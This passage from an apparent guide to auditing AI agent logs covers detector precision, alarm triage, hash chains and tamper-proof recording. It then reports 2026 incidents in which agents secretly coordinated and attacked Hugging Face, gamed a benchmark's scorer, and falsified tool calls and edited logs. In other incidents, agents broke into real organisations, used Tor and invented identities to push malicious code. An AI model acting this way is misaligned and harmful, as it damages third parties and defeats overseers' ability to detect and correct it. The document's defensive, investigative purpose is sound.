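| George and colleagues' combined method | 2.0% | 62% | 4.2% |
| *TraceAegis* with DeepSeek-V3, clinic | 3.3% | 96.7% | 2.8% |
| *Trajectory Guard*, both sets | 5% | 94% | 1.8% |

XGBoost's 21% precision is based on a single false alarm among about 271 good runs, so its true precision at the shop could be anywhere from about 5% to 90%. The shop would need to test it on many thousands of good runs to get a more reliable estimate, but its logs contain plenty of them.

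Naagarajan and Streif make a similar calculation for their own detector. At a false positive rate of 10%, its precision is 25% if one run in 20 fails and 6% if one in 100 does. At the shop's rate, its precision would be about 0.6%.

### Reducing the number of runs to read

If each alarm takes two minutes to check, 5,090 alarms take about 170 hours, or a full day's work for 21 people. The shop has several ways to reduce this. The table uses the detector from the beginning of the section and invented figures for the alternatives:

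| Method | Runs to read per day | Bad runs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Read every alarm | 5,090 | 95 |
| Raise the threshold: recall 60%, false positive rate 0.2% | 260 | 60 |
| Require a second detector to agree, with unrelated errors | 326 | 76 |
| Require a second detector to agree, with half the false alarms in common | 2,574 | 76 |
| Read a random tenth of the alarms | 509 | About 10 |

Reviewing runs from the highest score down has the same effect as raising the threshold until the alarms fit the time available. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using detectors to rank runs for human review. The shop can also rank alarms by expected loss. If an alarm about a $48,213 refund has a 2% chance of being real, the expected loss is $964, so it should come before an alarm involving $30 with a 50% chance, where the expected loss is $15.

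A second detector helps most if its mistakes differ from the first's. In the table, the second detector flags 80% of the bad runs and, if its errors are unrelated to the first's, 5% of the good ones. If both detectors react to long runs, they will share many false alarms. In a real example, George and colleagues combined two checks that complement each other. Adding the similarity check to the sequence check cut false alarms from roughly 115 to 30 and missed only about one more bad loop.

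Requiring detectors to agree misses any bad run that only one of them flags. Naagarajan and Streif instead add their signals together on a common scale, so one very high score can be enough to flag a run. Weighting every signal equally worked almost as well as using labelled failures to choose the weights (an AUROC of 0.859 against 0.862). The shop could therefore combine its signals without collecting labels first, although it would still need to check that the ranking is useful.

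A random sample of alarms is enough if the shop mainly wants to find recurring bugs. If one bug causes 40 of the 95 real alarms, a random tenth of all alarms will include at least one of those 40 98.5% of the time. The other customers affected won't be helped until someone fixes the bug and searches the log for similar runs.

The shop should also read a daily sample of 200 runs that the detector didn't flag, to find common failures that the detector doesn't recognize at all. If 1% of the unflagged runs had such a failure, the sample would have an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The sample can't measure recall, because it has only about a 1% chance of including one of the five bad runs that the detector missed.

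The audit log should also record the alarms and what the reviewers decided. Naagarajan and Streif point out that an operator could use a lightweight detector to find failed runs and quietly remove them instead of investigating.

### Simple queries or trained detectors

Queries need no training data, and each alarm comes with a reason. An auditor can run the same query on the same log a year later and get the same list. Queries can also find many of the faults in the published tests, including repeated calls, recorded errors and steps in the wrong order. For the kettle refund, comparing the amount with the total paid is simpler and more reliable than any detector described here.

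The usual objection to queries is that someone has to think of each one first. Nobody would write a rule for every unsuitable combination of symptom and department, or for every step that doesn't fit a customer's request. *TraceAegis* learned such relations from past runs, and its profile gave better results than the language models alone. A trained detector can also combine weak signals that would each cause too many false alarms on their own.

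But a trained detector needs good examples of normal behavior, and these go out of date when the agent changes. The detector's score doesn't show what is wrong, so a person still has to read the run. The published evidence also comes mostly from artificial faults, and none of these studies reports both recall and false alarms on the ordinary traffic of a working system.

The shop should therefore start with queries for the failures it knows about, and compare any trained detector with a simple count of the steps in each run before paying for it. If the detector does better on the shop's own runs, it can rank the remaining runs for review. When reviewers find a new kind of failure, the shop can often write a query to find earlier cases in the old logs.

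## Whether the record can be trusted, and what investigators learned from logs in 2026

Searching old logs for earlier cases of a failure works only if the logs are reliable. If the shop finds no other refund that equals its order number, the mistake may never have happened before, or the log may have missed it. Three properties matter here:

- A log is complete if it holds everything relevant to the question.
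- An entry is authentic if it was true when the software wrote it.
- A log is unaltered if nobody has changed, removed or inserted entries since then.

A log can lack any one of these and still have the other two:

| Missing property | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The agent pays a refund through a script that the harness doesn't log | A payment on the bank statement that matches no run |
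| Authentic | The harness logs 48.20 dollars before a faulty payment module turns it into 4,820 | A different amount in the payment system's own record |
| Unaltered | An employee later changes 48,213 to 48.20 in the log | A hash chain |

An authentic log entry records what the agent actually wrote, whether or not it was true. The entry for the agent's last message, "refund of 48.20 on its way", is authentic because the agent did send that message, even though the message was false.

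### How a hash chain works

In a hash chain, each entry stores a digest, which is a hash of the entry's own content together with the digest of the entry before it:

```
digest of entry n = H(content of entry n, digest of entry n-1)
```

Real systems use a cryptographic hash function for H, such as SHA-256. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the amount in each entry, in cents, and a much simpler function:

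```
digest = remainder of (31 * previous digest + amount) divided by 997
```

| Entry | Amount in cents | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Order lookup | 4,820 | 31 × 0 + 4,820 = 4,820 | 832 |
| 2. Refund | 4,821,300 | 31 × 832 + 4,821,300 = 4,847,092 | 675 |
| 3. Message to the customer | 4,820 | 31 × 675 + 4,820 = 25,745 | 820 |

Suppose an employee changes the refund in entry 2 to 4,820 cents to hide the error. The digest of entry 2 should now be 702, but the log still has 675. If the employee corrects that digest too, the digest of entry 3 should be 660 instead of 820. Each correction makes the next digest wrong, all the way to the end of the log.

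An employee who can write to the whole log can recalculate every digest so that the chain looks valid again. The shop will notice only if it has kept the original final digest, 820, somewhere the employee can't reach, such as with an outside auditor.

The outside copy also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, the remaining two entries form a valid chain that ends in 675, and the log contains no sign of a third entry. If the shop sends the auditor a digest every hour, someone could still rewrite or delete the entries made since the last digest.

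The example's simple function would be useless in practice, because lowering the refund by exactly 997 cents leaves the digest unchanged. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

A hash chain can't make a log complete or authentic. A payment that the harness never logged leaves no gap in the chain. If the harness logs the wrong amount, the chain preserves it. To find such errors, the shop has to compare the log with a separate record of the same events, such as the payment system's.

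### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run commands on the machine that holds its log might be able to edit entries, stop the logging software or rebuild the chain. The recorder should therefore be append-only and run on a separate machine that the agent has no password or key for. The copies of the digests should be kept in a third place, so that a single break-in can't reach both the log and the copies.

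This protects the entries once the recorder has them. If the recorder relies on reports from the agent's own machine, the agent may still be able to influence those reports. For payments, a gateway in front of the payment system avoids this problem.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents provided a real test of these precautions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a test program and retrieve a secret value as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared software repository, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The attack began in earnest on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

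These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They worked mainly with about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the agents' main message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files.

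The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request each dataset. OpenAI had deactivated the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't query it or use it for live re-runs, though they could still reconstruct what the agents had done.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check what was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages were about Hugging Face, and METR found the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

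For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that selected every ExploitGym run from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR repeated its test with 100 new messages and found the exact action that had written 93 of them. It attributed six more to an agent in the set without finding the action. (The published breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its figures is slightly off.)

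METR concludes that the agents in its final set wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts include a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The sample supports these estimates only roughly, because even with 99 of 100 messages attributed, the true share written by these agents could be just under 95%.

In two cases, the transcript had lost the part of the run in which the agent wrote the message, because the agent's container (the isolated environment in which it worked) had been reset. The messages survived on the board, where the agent later found them and noted that it didn't remember sending them.

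The shop can run the same test by choosing 100 payments from its bank statement and looking for the run behind each one. The test can only find missing entries for events that the second record covers. METR's test could not reveal messages that the agents exchanged elsewhere, and METR found evidence of some, including files shared through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the repository. This is consistent with METR's understanding, but METR didn't check the figure carefully.

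### False and altered entries

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had falsified, all of them small tests as far as METR could tell. A hash chain would have preserved these false entries and confirmed them as unaltered. METR looked for larger or subtler falsifications and found none, but it can't rule them out.

Many agents also tried to change their logs afterwards. They could edit some log files inside their containers, but METR recorded its transcripts through a separate mechanism, so the edits didn't affect the evidence. This is a good reason to keep the log that investigators rely on where agents can't edit it.

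The copy of the message board is less secure because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after some agents had obtained administrator access to the system that ran the repository. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw them succeed, and it thinks material changes are unlikely. If OpenAI had stored a digest of the board's contents elsewhere each day, investigators could have checked directly for changes.

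According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), OpenAI found that its agents had hacked parts of the company's internal systems. This raises a wider concern about whether its internal records can be trusted. METR found no successful changes to earlier transcript entries up to 13 July, but it can't rule out that agents made such changes later, when they gained access to more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

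OpenAI itself erased some evidence while fixing an earlier outage. Heavy use by the agents had taken down the repository on 4 July. Two days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. An operator who needs to reset a system during an incident should copy its contents first.

### Putting events in order without timestamps

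The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the missing times with the time and computing power available. METR instead looked for moments when an agent had learned the time from a tool result, for example by running a command to check the date. It then estimated the times in between by counting transcript entries.

Suppose an agent saw the time 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260. Entry 220 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 10:10. This assumes that every entry took the same amount of time. If the command at entry 201 ran for 25 minutes, entry 220 happened at about 10:27.

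To measure such errors, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 of these tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. However, known times tend to occur close together, so the tests provide little evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. METR also compared its times for 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI. The times taken from tool results were accurate to within seconds, and the estimates to within a few minutes.

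This is accurate enough to establish the order of the main events. An agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July. Early the next day, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and at around 16:00 another agent was able to run its own code there. These steps were hours apart, so an error of a few minutes doesn't change their order. Such an error could matter if investigators wanted to know which of two agents made a discovery first. The messages can help then, because an agent can't have read a message before another agent wrote it.

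### What the logs revealed about motives

METR's reading of the transcripts suggests that the attack grew mainly out of the agents' attempts to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability, and agents given these impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. Early coverage, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, instead described the goal as stealing solutions to the benchmark.

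The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret values without breaking into anything. Their reasoning shows they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the values.

A language model labelled the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts, so most were labelled with both motives. It labelled the scorer as the main motive for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully and found the two motives hard to separate, so the ranking is plausible but not certain.

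The transcripts also show that the agents often recognized the attack as outside their task. METR searched for agents that had considered warning a person and found three to six real examples, but none of these agents sent a warning.

Models did most of the reading because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, with roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, and the model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these automated analysts missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. In a third case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive.

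Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception in Sol's analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed any. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check.

### The terms of METR's access

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior, and OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, and they continued to break into OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the causes of the behavior in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

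OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from what it notes in the text.

The main criticism of these terms is that the company under investigation set the limits of the investigation. The agents were already coordinating on the first day of the chosen period, so transcripts from that period can't show how the coordination began. On this view, METR should have insisted on earlier records or declined to take part. METR accepted no payment. It acknowledges that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

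METR also had good reasons to accept the terms. It published the limits alongside its findings, and OpenAI provided much more data after METR pointed out the gaps. If METR had declined, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. The transcripts also show how the July board started. An agent, apparently unaware of any earlier board, found it could leave messages in the repository and asked for help with its task. The report is therefore strong evidence about what happened during those days, but it can't explain why the models were so inclined to cooperate this way.

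METR had set out what a fuller investigation would need shortly before it began work at OpenAI. As The Decoder summarizes the proposal, companies should record incidents systematically, and independent researchers should lead or closely review the investigation of the worst ones. The table compares the proposed access with what METR received:

| Proposed access | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
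| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly complete for the board during the chosen period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |

For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changes. This would be the training equivalent of editing one step of a run and continuing from there, but much more expensive. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests publishing a narrower report first so the basic facts come out sooner.

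### How other cases came to light

OpenAI had kept the transcripts that METR studied, but nobody had read them in time to stop the attack. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI later conceded in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

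Other organisations have since described how they discovered similar incidents. The table gives the time from the first known act to the operator's discovery:

| Incident | What revealed it | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's test, from 25 July | Network traffic leaving the test system | About three days |
| Hugging Face attack, July | Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its agents | At least a week |
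| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | A later review of stored training and evaluation runs | Six to eight weeks |
| Anthropic's evaluations, from April | A later review of stored transcripts | 12 to 16 weeks |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour.

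AISI discovered the problem from the network record but needed the transcripts to understand it. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. Someone who read only the public page after the edits could have been misled, so investigators need their own copy of the original posts.

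AISI was also somewhat lucky that the agent used Tor to get around network restrictions, because that triggered the alert. An ordinary connection might not have stood out on a machine allowed to use the internet. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and it is now adding some.

Anthropic searched old transcripts and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the review of 141,006 runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified the three incidents, the earliest from April. The two organisations Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

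The evidence had been in the transcripts for months, and searching for it took Anthropic about a day. Reading runs at random would probably not have helped, because only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. In AISI's test, where 10 of 122 runs were affected, a random sample of 20 would have had an 85% chance of including at least one.

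A query for a specific violation, such as a response from a public internet address, would have been more useful, because the environments were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic says that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the evaluation logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, knew that the machines were online, which may explain why nobody thought to run such a check.

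The Australian case took less time to discover but much longer to report. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack.

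Documents from the Australian parliament give more precise dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI didn't email the agency responsible for Medicare until 10 September. It used a public address for security tips, and nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. The email came 12 weeks after the breach. The difficulty of finding the breach in the logs can explain only the part of that delay before OpenAI knew about it, which leaves about four weeks unexplained.

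The Australian government hadn't detected the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said in an email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. If OpenAI's logs are incomplete, the review could have missed such access. The government could check this independently against the portal's own server logs, if it still has them.

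OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. It can review only the runs whose logs it has kept.

An operator's record of its own response can also matter. In a letter published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026), several US states asked OpenAI for all materials on how it discovered the Hugging Face intrusion and on any internal review. To answer such a request, a company needs logs of alarms and reviewers' decisions as well as logs of the agents' runs.

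In one case, outsiders identified the agents from a public record. OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki as a message board, and the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and that the activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. Neither detail proves that the agents were OpenAI's, since anyone can choose such a name and the timing could be a coincidence. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites in this way. Raphael Satter of Reuters reported that company officials had known about the German case for weeks.
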